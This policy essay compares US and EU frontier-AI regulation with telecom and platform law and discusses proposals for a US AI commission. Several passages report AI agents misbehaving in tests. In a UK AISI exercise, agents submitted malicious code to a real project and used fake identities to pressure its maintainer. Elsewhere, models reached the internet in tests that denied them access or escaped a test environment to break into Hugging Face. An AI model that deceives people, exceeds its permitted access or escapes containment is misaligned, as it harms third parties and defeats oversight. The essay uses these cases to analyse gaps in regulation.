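Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted part of the critics' case. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. But he also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, which is an argument for more regulation of models, and he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

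### Who mentioned the internet

Few of the critics based their case on the internet. Midha compared models to databases, and the bill to making car manufacturers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. In its letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued from software in general, which it said the law normally regulates only when companies offer it to consumers. The letter's reference to internet law is a footnote citing a 1997 Supreme Court case on online speech. Several Democrats on the House Science Committee mentioned the internet in their letter only as a way for models published in other states to reach California. Newsom's message does not mention the internet.

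Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, was the clearest exception among the open letter's signers. He wrote that open-source software had been the lifeblood of the internet and added, "Regulate use cases." After the veto, the a16z partner Martin Casado made the comparison with the internet at more length in Fortune (2024). He wanted regulators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning new kinds of risk that require a real change in policy, and gave the computer threats of the early internet as an example. He thus conceded that a general-purpose technology can create dangers that older law does not cover.

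The evidence that the argument came from telecom policy is weak for the fight over SB 1047 and stronger for the campaign that followed. The bill's critics took the vocabulary of layers from computing, where it is common, and most of their precedents from other products. Later, Matt Perault, who heads AI policy at a16z, discussed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 with Adam Thierer and the analyst Blair Levin in the R Street Institute's *Beyond Preemption*.

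### Did the law really leave general technology alone?

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that governments have long regulated technology by "how it's used, not how it's made", and points out that no single law governs how computers are built. This is only partly true, because regulators approve aircraft designs and medicines before anyone can sell them, and computers have had to meet FCC limits on radio interference since the early 1980s.

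Congress has also regulated the design of communications networks for public safety. A 1994 law requires telephone companies to build their systems so that police with a court order can tap a line, and the FCC later extended it to broadband. That duty applies to the whole network, whatever its customers use it for. In 2024, hackers linked to China reportedly got into the wiretapping systems of American telephone companies, which supports one of a16z's objections to SB 1047, that attackers could exploit a compulsory shutdown mechanism.

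### A model holds the capability itself

If two criminals plan a poisoning by phone, the telephone company adds nothing to what they know, and to stop them it would have to listen to everyone's calls. A model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon would supply the skill the beginner lacked. Its developer can test for that ability once, before release, and add filters or train the model to refuse. Midha compares models to databases, which is a closer analogy than a telephone line because a database holds information. But a database returns what someone put into it, while a model can work out the next step for a particular user, and an AI agent can carry it out.

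The end-to-end principle can still help divide checks between models and applications, because some checks need information that only the application has. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model lacks the information to determine whether the email is for marketing or for a scam. An email provider that sees the same message go to a million strangers has a much better chance of determining this.

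Other checks need information or control that only the developer has. The airline that builds a booking assistant can't test whether the underlying model can help make a weapon, stop thieves from copying it, or see what it does inside the developer's offices. Applied consistently, the principle gives duties to both layers.

### The UK test of July 2026

The case for regulating uses also assumes that harm begins when somebody uses a finished product. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

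In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed there was no legitimate solution. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often models behave like this. Anthropic separately found four incidents in which Claude was online during tests whose builders had told it that it had no internet access. A review of 9.2 million flagged transcripts found no others as serious.

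The case matters for the layers argument because nobody had misused the models. The user was a government laboratory running an authorised test, and the agents resorted to deception to finish the task it had set. When a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that disabled thousands of computers on the early internet in 1988, prosecutors could charge him under an existing computer crime law. A law against malicious users would not have applied at AISI, because no user there was malicious.

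In 2024, Midha called it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and described safety concerns as largely theoretical. Midha was talking about models that build weapons of mass destruction, and nothing in the AISI test resembles that. Still, AISI writes that this kind of deception in pursuit of a goal had been "largely theoretical" until recently.

Supporters of use-level rules can reasonably answer that AISI was using the models, so a duty on anyone who runs powerful agents to contain them would have applied to it. AISI's own remedies are of this kind, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring during tests. But a16z meant something narrower by "use". In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, the partner Guido Appenzeller says regulation usually makes the most sense once "there's actually a product that hits the market". Containment also does not change the model's tendency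 to deceive people when a task is hard. That tendency comes from its training, and the developer is best placed to correct it.

### Unforeseeable uses and ageing thresholds

Developers have difficulty foreseeing what customers will do. A model that finds security flaws for a hospital can also find them for a thief, and the developer may never learn which customer is which. A general duty to prevent harm might also discourage developers from trying better safety methods. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Newsom that under SB 1047 the safest course legally would be "to do exactly what everyone else is doing", so every developer would end up with the same safety practices and miss the same risks.

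The House Science Committee Democrats proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is a sensible use of layers, because someone who wants to make a virus still has to obtain laboratory supplies, even with a model's help. Such controls do not help against cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

The critics' strongest argument is against thresholds based on computing power. According to a16z's letter, the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model had taken 3 × 10^25 operations would pass SB 1047's main threshold of 10^26 in about ten months. The letter compared this with the 1990s export controls on supercomputers, whose limits today's smartphones would exceed. In a16z's interview with Midha, the interviewer claimed that a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s had enough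 computing power to fall under the bill. But the threshold counts the total operations used to train a model, not a computer's speed. A computer doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to reach 10^26.

The letter also argued that the $100 million cost limit did little to protect start-ups, because even early-stage ones routinely spent more than that on training, and many had raised well over that sum to do so. But the limit applied to the cost of training a single model, not a company's total training costs. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes the bill as aimed squarely at large companies.

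A threshold of 10^26 operations can also be too high. By common estimates, DeepSeek-V3 got its strong results with about a thirtieth of that. Newsom's warning about smaller models was therefore sound, and it applies equally to the law he signed the following year.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed the group's recommendations. Newsom approved it exactly one year after rejecting SB 1047. An official legislative analysis calls it "a very light-touch approach". "Light-touch" was also the term for 1990s internet policy, but this law regulates the general-purpose layer.

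New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the ban on release and brought the act into line with California's law.

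| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took over 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same as SB 53, and file ownership details with the state |
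| Models used only inside the company | Assess the risk before any use beyond training and testing | Send the state a summary of any risk assessments, normally every three months | Same as SB 53 |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Businesses that only deploy a model | No safety duties | No duties | No duties |

Both laws that passed put their duties on developers, so the critics of SB 1047 lost the argument about which layer to regulate, though they won most of the argument about how strictly to regulate it. MultiState (2025) contrasts SB 53 with laws aimed at businesses that use AI with customers, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts it with Colorado's law on high-risk systems. States can adopt both kinds of rule because they address different harms.

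The text published by the New York State Senate meets several of the critics' objections. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It leaves out information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, which is close to Casado's idea of marginal risk. A developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The revenue test protects start-ups from the heaviest duties and resembles Perault's later suggestion that thresholds should reflect a company's market presence. But a small company with a dangerous model would also escape those duties.

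Because each developer writes its own framework, the laws also avoid the problem Chilson sees in uniform safety practices, but a developer can write a weak framework. New York's Act sets no minimum safety standard for these frameworks, though the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its framework and up to $3 million for later ones.

New York's Act deals directly with harm that arises before any customer has access to a model. A large developer has to explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But the reporting rules would probably not cover an episode like AISI's. Giving a model to an outside tester does not count as deploying it, and the tester's work is not the developer's internal use. An incident is reportable if it causes death, injury or catastrophic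 harm, or if a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents in the UK deceived a stranger, who caught them. Legislators might still want to know about this near miss, for the same reason that aviation regulators collect such reports.

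## From EU platform law to duties for general-purpose AI

The European Union imposed duties on developers of the most capable models before California or New York did. The AI Act of 2024 requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term the EU had already applied to social networks and search engines in the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. The DSA grew out of a directive from 2000 that set rules for when a website is liable for what its users post.

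### From single posts to systemic risks

Under Article 14 of the Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000, a host lost its protection from liability if it learned that content was illegal and did not remove it promptly. If a plumber showed a review site that a customer's accusation was plainly unlawful, the site could lose its protection by leaving the accusation up. An American site would probably keep its protection under Section 230. Article 15 stopped member states from requiring hosts to monitor everything they stored.

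These rules dealt with one post at a time, so they missed harms that many posts cause together. For example, a recommendation system can show a teenager with an eating disorder thousands of dieting videos, each of them lawful.

The full title of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) describes it as amending the 2000 directive. It moved the host's protection into its own Article 6 almost unchanged and added duties that increase with a service's size. The heaviest apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10 percent of its population, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. Article 34 requires these companies to assess four groups of systemic risk:

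- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm to public health and to minors, and gender-based violence.

Article 35 then requires them to reduce the risks they find.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the term "systemic risk" to the study of bank failures that spread from one institution to the next. After the 2008 crisis, the EU defined it in law as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. The Digital Services Act (DSA) uses the term without defining it.

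### How the term reached AI models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and placed few duties on companies that only supplied a model. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how this changed. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed on a position that let developers avoid the rules if their terms forbade high-risk uses. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for every foundation model.

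In October 2023 Spain, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed three tiers of rules. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement, describes transparency rules for all foundation models and extra requirements for "very capable" ones. The third tier covered general-purpose systems used at scale. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked negotiators to drop that tier and complained of poorly defined concepts. In November Spain proposed that the Commission alone enforce some of the model rules, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The Commission already had that role for the largest platforms.

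The December 2023 deal kept two tiers. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy, and developers of models with systemic risk must do much more. Kutterer concludes that this structure follows the DSA, which sets basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for the very large. A developer's right to argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act. Annex XIII, which lists other grounds for designating a model, presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Digital Markets Act also uses a threshold of 10,000 business users to help identify gatekeepers.

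This is good evidence for the origin test, and it rests on more than resemblance, since Recital 118 of the AI Act refers to the DSA's risk rules and coordinates the two laws. The EU took the structure from platform law, but the computing threshold that triggers the duties came from AI safety and governance researchers. Negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, and a prominent paper published in July 2023 had used 10^26 as its example.

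| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users in the EU (Article 33) | Developers of models as capable as the most advanced; the law presumes this above 10^25 training operations (Article 51) |
| How a company contests its status | In court | By giving the Commission reasons, and then in court (Article 52) |
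| Risk assessment | Every year, and before launching functions likely to have a critical effect on the risks (Article 34) | Testing, and assessment of risks from development, release and use (Article 55) |
| Incidents | No general duty; hosts must report suspected crimes that threaten life (Article 18) | Report serious incidents without undue delay (Article 55) |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year, which the company pays for (Article 37) | No compulsory audit; the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so (Article 92) |
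| Access for researchers | Approved researchers can request internal data (Article 40) | None |
| Codes | Voluntary codes of conduct (Article 45) | Voluntary codes of practice (Article 56) |
| Enforcer and maximum fine | The Commission; 6 percent of worldwide turnover (Articles 56 and 74) | The Commission; 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Articles 88 and 101) |

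Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, treats the two laws as a single method of regulation. The company identifies the risks and chooses the remedies, and the Commission supervises. Neither law clearly requires a company to deal with every risk it finds.

### What did not carry over

Model developers did not get the protection from liability that the DSA gives hosts. Article 2(5) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the DSA's liability rules unchanged. The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews showed that those rules do little to protect a company when its own model wrote the text.

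The larger difference is in how anyone knows that a risk exists. If the worry is false stories before an election, a platform can count how many people saw a story, change its ranking system and check whether fewer people see the next one. A 2023 study of Russian disinformation, prepared for the Commission, worked roughly this way. It weighed how dangerous the content was against the size of its audience, so very dangerous material counted as systemic even if few people saw it.

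This method works much less well for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. There may be no past incidents to count, and a single user could be enough to cause a disaster, so the developer has to test what the model can do and infer what a criminal might achieve with it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) ties systemic risk under the AI Act to a model's underlying capabilities, which could have widespread effects before any specific deployment. Palumbo adds that a model can pose such a risk even if it has few customers, whereas the DSA selects platforms by their number of users.

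A platform must also predict the effects of a major new function before launch, but it can soon check the prediction against the effects on real users. An AI developer that predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe may never find out whether it was right.

The computing threshold is therefore a weaker trigger than the user count. The number of users directly measures how many people a platform can affect, although companies still dispute how to count them. Zalando, a German online shop, argued that it should count only customers who saw other sellers' listings, but the EU's General Court ruled against it in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which customers those were. Computing power only suggests what a model might be able to do. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model that could lower the barriers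 to developing bioweapons, falls into a blind spot. The Act's wording is ambiguous about such models, and the Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly.

### What the platform duties have achieved

The Commission has acted quickly when a required document was missing. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain without first giving the Commission a risk assessment. The Commission opened a case, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days. In August TikTok made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

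Judging whether a company has done enough takes much longer. The Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. The fine covered misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers. The Commission had also investigated whether X did enough about illegal content and manipulation, a question closer to the core of the systemic-risk duties, but the fine did not settle it.

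Audits, which platforms first published in late 2024, have a similar limit. An auditor can check whether a complaints system works or an assessment exists, but there is no agreed measure of whether a platform has reduced the danger to civic discourse enough. Outside researchers could not request internal data under the DSA until the detailed rules took effect in October 2025, three years after the law's adoption.

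If AI enforcement follows the same pattern, developers will produce the required documents fairly quickly, but disputes over whether their safety measures are adequate will last for years. Matters could be worse under the AI Act because, unlike platform law, it does not require developers to pay for a yearly audit and gives independent researchers no right of access, a gap Kutterer noted in 2024. The public will therefore depend more on what developers and the Commission choose to disclose.

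### The 2025 Code of Practice

Article 55 is brief, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing risk and reports to the Commission on each new model. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. The deadline for the first report of a serious incident ranges from two days, if a model has disrupted critical infrastructure, to fifteen days, if it has caused serious injury.

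The drafters argued most over which risks to include. The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second separated these from "additional risks for consideration", such as threats to fundamental rights, and critics objected that this made large-scale discrimination optional. The final text specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
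- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must still consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will happen much in practice.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese companies. X remained subject to the DSA after leaving the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023. Meta likewise remains subject to the AI Act, and under Article 55 it must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

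The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, explains that only official European standards can create a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume a company complies. Signing the code of practice therefore gives a company less legal protection than Hacker and colleagues suggest when they write that signatories benefit from this presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

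### Enforcement begins

The rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes draft procedures for access to models, including their source code and weights (the numbers that training produces).

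The European Commission planned to start with technical talks with developers rather than penalties. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such talks its "first tool of choice" and says that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The phrase "simple request" also appears in the DSA's rules on investigations and, before that, in EU antitrust procedure.

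The Commission may not have enough people to supervise general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

The duty to report incidents may also be too narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI may not have been legally obliged to report it. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death or serious damage to property, and Article 2(8) exempts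 testing before a model goes on the market. The Code also asks for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, but whether it covers a break-in during testing may depend on whether the models were already on sale. New York's law has a similar gap for near misses.

### What the omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, left the model duties and their August enforcement date in place. It mostly delayed the rules for high-risk uses, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

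For models, the main change concerns supervision. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office alone now oversees AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model. It also oversees AI inside very large platforms and search engines, where the two laws overlap.

That overlap matters in cases like Grok, X's chatbot, whose sexual images of real people spread on a platform run by the same corporate group. The EU AI Act's *Recital 118* puts a model inside a very large platform under the DSA's risk rules. It presumes that the platform has met the matching AI Act duties unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. This saves companies duplicate work, but Hacker and colleagues warn that assessing the model and the platform separately would miss how each makes the other more harmful, so the presumption makes sense only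 if the two are assessed together.

### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

Critics of the DSA mainly complain that its list of systemic risks is open-ended and the term is undefined, which leaves platforms and regulators to bargain over its meaning. Palumbo finds no settled theory of how a digital service damages a whole social system, or of when harm to individual rights becomes systemic. Companies therefore make political choices. For example, a platform may restrict lawful posts because it judges that the danger to elections outweighs its users' freedom of expression.

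The AI Act does define systemic risk, but the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues test this requirement on made-up answers. In one study, GPT-3.5 invented information 40 percent of the time and GPT-4 29 percent. Since the better model does this less often, it is hard to call the problem specific to advanced models, although more people may believe the better model's mistakes. The DSA would cover a made-up claim about an election candidate if it appeared on a very large platform. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA handles systemic risk better, and they would remove the AI Act's link to the most advanced models.

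The European Commission responds by describing systemic risks more plainly, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Defenders can add that legislators could not have listed every danger of a technology that changes within months, and that a code is easier to revise than a statute. Most developers can also use the computing threshold, whatever its faults, to judge whether the rules are likely to apply to them.

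This answer works better for some risks than for others. The Code's four specified risks are fairly concrete. For example, a developer can test whether a model helps a beginner plan a biological attack more than a search engine would, though the developer still has to decide how much help is too much. No comparable test exists for damage to "society as a whole". Some critics want the law to be precise, while others want it to cover discrimination and false information. The Code gained much of its precision by leaving those harms off its main list.

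## Proposals for an AI commission modelled on the FCC

The EU has an office that supervises the most capable AI models, but the United States has no equivalent. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the 1996 Act took effect, thinks Congress should create one. His chapter in the collection by Jamison and colleagues proposes an Artificial Intelligence Commission, a bipartisan body of experts like the FCC. Mark Jamison and Adam Thierer, writing in the same volume, think the FCC's history is a reason not to create such a commission.

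### What Hundt wants the commission to do

Hundt observes that the United States has usually responded to technological upheaval by creating a new agency. Congress created a railway regulator in 1887, the FCC after the radio boom of the 1920s, and the Atomic Energy Commission the year after the bombing of Japan. When the internet arrived, the FCC already existed and needed only new powers. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (Hundt, 2026), he adds that more than a dozen congressional committees now have some oversight of AI, but no single group of officials works closely with AI companies.

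He gives nine reasons for a commission. The first is the danger that AI might help someone build a virus that causes a worse pandemic than any before, or might escape human control. The other reasons are mostly economic. The commission would plan for a collapse in AI investment, prepare retraining for people who lose their jobs, watch for companies that stifle competition, and shape policy towards China. It would also help spread the benefits of AI to people the market might miss.

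His most specific idea is an auction for data centre sites. Communities could choose to bid by offering land and zoning permission, developers would offer benefits such as cheap clean power, and the government would match communities with developers. The FCC ran a similar two-sided auction when it bought spectrum (radio frequencies) from television stations and sold it to mobile companies.

Hundt says much less about the commission's legal powers. It would write rules through public notice and comment, report to Congress and the president, and work with the states. He does not propose that it license developers, set safety standards for models or stop a release, so he offers the fewest tools for his first reason for creating it.

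### The successes he cites

Hundt's best evidence is the mobile phone market. The FCC used to give away radio licences after hearings or by lottery, and the regional Bell companies received their first mobile licences that way. Congress authorised auctions in 1993. In the largest early auction, which ended in March 1995, 18 bidders paid about $7 billion for 99 licences.

To prevent a monopoly, the FCC capped the amount of spectrum one company could buy in each area, so that at least five companies would compete there. It later set the price of connecting a mobile call to a landline at about a tenth of a cent a minute. Without that rule, the Bell companies could have charged new mobile companies high prices to reach almost everyone with a phone. The FCC then left the companies alone. It did not set retail prices, and it refused to impose the technical standard that European governments favoured.

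This is a real achievement, but Hundt exaggerates it. He says the United States led the world in adopting digital mobile phones, but his chart compares the country with the world average, which any rich country would beat. In 2000 the United States had about 39 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, while Italy, Finland and Britain, which all used the European standard, each had more than 70. He also leaves out the 1996 auction for smaller companies. The largest winner, NextWave, went bankrupt, and the FCC cancelled its licences, which the Supreme Court ruled illegal in 2003. Much of that spectrum sat unused in the meantime.

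Hundt's other main success is E-Rate, which subsidises internet access for schools and libraries through a charge on phone bills. He reports that more than 90 percent of classrooms had access within a few years. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan found in 2006 that the subsidy connected many more classrooms in California but did not measurably raise test scores. E-Rate is a good precedent for giving schools access to AI, but it gives little reason to expect that access alone will improve what pupils learn.

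### The regrets

Hundt thinks Congress should have repealed Section 230 or, better, given the FCC power to limit how platforms use algorithms. He also blames antitrust enforcement. His FCC expected the low cost of publishing online to keep any company from dominating, and did not foresee that a service would become more valuable as more people joined it. It objected when the regional Bell companies began to merge, but could not persuade the Justice Department to stop them.

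These regrets complicate Hundt's case. The FCC of the 1990s had excellent staff, including economists who hired future Nobel laureates to help design its auctions, but it still missed the two developments he now considers most harmful. Expertise helped the agency carry out a plan much more than it helped the agency foresee what would go wrong. An AI commission would need a way to discover its own mistakes, such as compulsory incident reports, and Hundt does not propose one.

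Hundt wishes the FCC had received power over algorithms, but that would also have given it power over speech. Thierer points to the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, who pressed broadcasters about the late-night hosts Jimmy Kimmel and Stephen Colbert. In Colbert's case, Carr invoked a rule from the 1930s that gives rival candidates equal time on the air. Carr calls this ordinary enforcement. Even if he is right, a commission with authority over model outputs could put the same pressure on AI companies.

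### Would an agency freeze the industry?

*Learning from the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (Jamison, 2026) argues that an AI commission would write rules that "freeze in time" industries that would otherwise change quickly. Its best example is the 1984 break-up of AT&T, after which a judge decided which new businesses the regional Bell companies could enter. The companies filed thousands of requests for exceptions, the Justice Department had to review each one, and the backlog turned the court into a slow regulator.

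Thierer adds that agencies rarely give up power unless Congress forces them to. In 1983 Congress told the FCC to presume that new communications technologies serve the public. Anyone other than the FCC who objected to one had to prove otherwise, and the agency had a year to decide. Thierer says the FCC mostly ignored the law. It did not drop its Morse code requirement for radio operators until 2007, or its rules on telegraphs and phone booths until 2025.

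The FCC's record of delay supports critics of a similar commission for AI. Engineers at Bell Labs described a cellular telephone network in 1947, but the first commercial service in the United States didn't open until 1983. The technology was not ready for much of that time, but the FCC also spent more than a decade deciding who could use which frequencies.

The FCC's record on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is mixed. The agency sided with AT&T against the Hush-a-Phone, a plastic cup that attached to a telephone's mouthpiece. But in 1969 it let a newcomer, MCI, sell private lines between Chicago and St Louis despite AT&T's objections. When MCI used its network to sell ordinary long-distance calls in 1975, the FCC ordered it to stop, and a federal appeals court overruled the agency two years later. An AI commission would face a similar risk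 of capture, because the people who understand frontier models best mostly work, or hope to work, for the companies that build them.

The mobile market is the strongest counterexample to Jamison's argument. In the same years that the FCC wrote network-sharing rules that courts rejected three times, it also wrote mobile rules that helped a competitive industry start. The mobile rules set how companies could enter the market but let them choose their own technology and prices. Jamison credits the 1996 Act with leaving mobile service largely unregulated. That is true of prices, but it leaves out the spectrum caps and the low connection charge. Agencies can avoid freezing an industry if they regulate a few conditions and leave the rest open.

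The FCC regularly lost in court. Hundt says it won only about half its appeals when he took over, and that he improved the rate by having the lawyers who would defend a rule in court help write it. Unanimous votes also helped, since judges often used a commissioner's written dissent as a reason to overturn a decision. He says the Supreme Court vindicated his commission's work in 1999, but that ruling went partly against the FCC.

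### What the Supreme Court has changed

Hundt's model depends on courts that defer to an agency's judgement and on commissioners who can disagree with the president's party without losing their jobs. That deference and that job protection have both weakened since 2024.

The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear statutes. In June 2025 the Court went further in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, holding that trial judges in private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's reading of the law on unwanted calls and faxes. A company could therefore obey a commission's interpretation for years and then lose a lawsuit because a judge read the statute differently.

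These rulings concern the meaning of laws. Judges still give agencies considerable room on questions of fact, provided they explain their reasoning. Whether a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen is a question of fact, but whether a fine-tuned copy counts as a new "frontier model" is a question of law. A commission that judged danger under a clearly written statute would be less vulnerable to *Loper Bright* than one that had to interpret a word like "impair", as the FCC did. Not all recent cases have gone against agencies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, also in June 2025, the Court upheld the way the FCC raises money for E-Rate.

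NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports a more serious setback in late June 2026, when the Court voted six to three to uphold President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC. Since 1914 the law had allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump cited none of these and told Slaughter her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

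Hundt considers the loss of bipartisanship worse than the loss of independence. A chair who needed the other party's commissioners had to compromise with them, and his own commission was nearly always unanimous. Congress could probably still reserve seats on an AI commission for each party, but a president could now dismiss the opposition's members and leave the seats empty. Something similar has happened at the FTC, where Trump removed both Democrats in March 2025. The FTC had no Democratic member when it voted 2–0 in July 2026 to propose its statement on AI accuracy.

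The 1934 Act never listed the grounds for removing an FCC commissioner, so commissioners had less protection from removal than people tend to assume. Presidents mostly left them in office out of custom. An AI commission created now would have neither law nor custom to protect it, and in practice it would differ little from an office whose head answers to a cabinet secretary. This considerably weakens Hundt's proposal, but not his arguments for expert staff, open rulemaking and legal deadlines, which Congress could require of any agency.

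### The Senate draft

The bills Congress is weighing do not create a commission. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that senators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies, under which developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

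Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) led the talks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were considering letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. Stan describes the main dispute as who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The senators had not published a text.

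In a letter released on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to go further (ARI 2026). Public Knowledge, which had long been active in the net neutrality fight, also signed. The bill's override of state law was therefore a problem for some groups that would be expected to support it.

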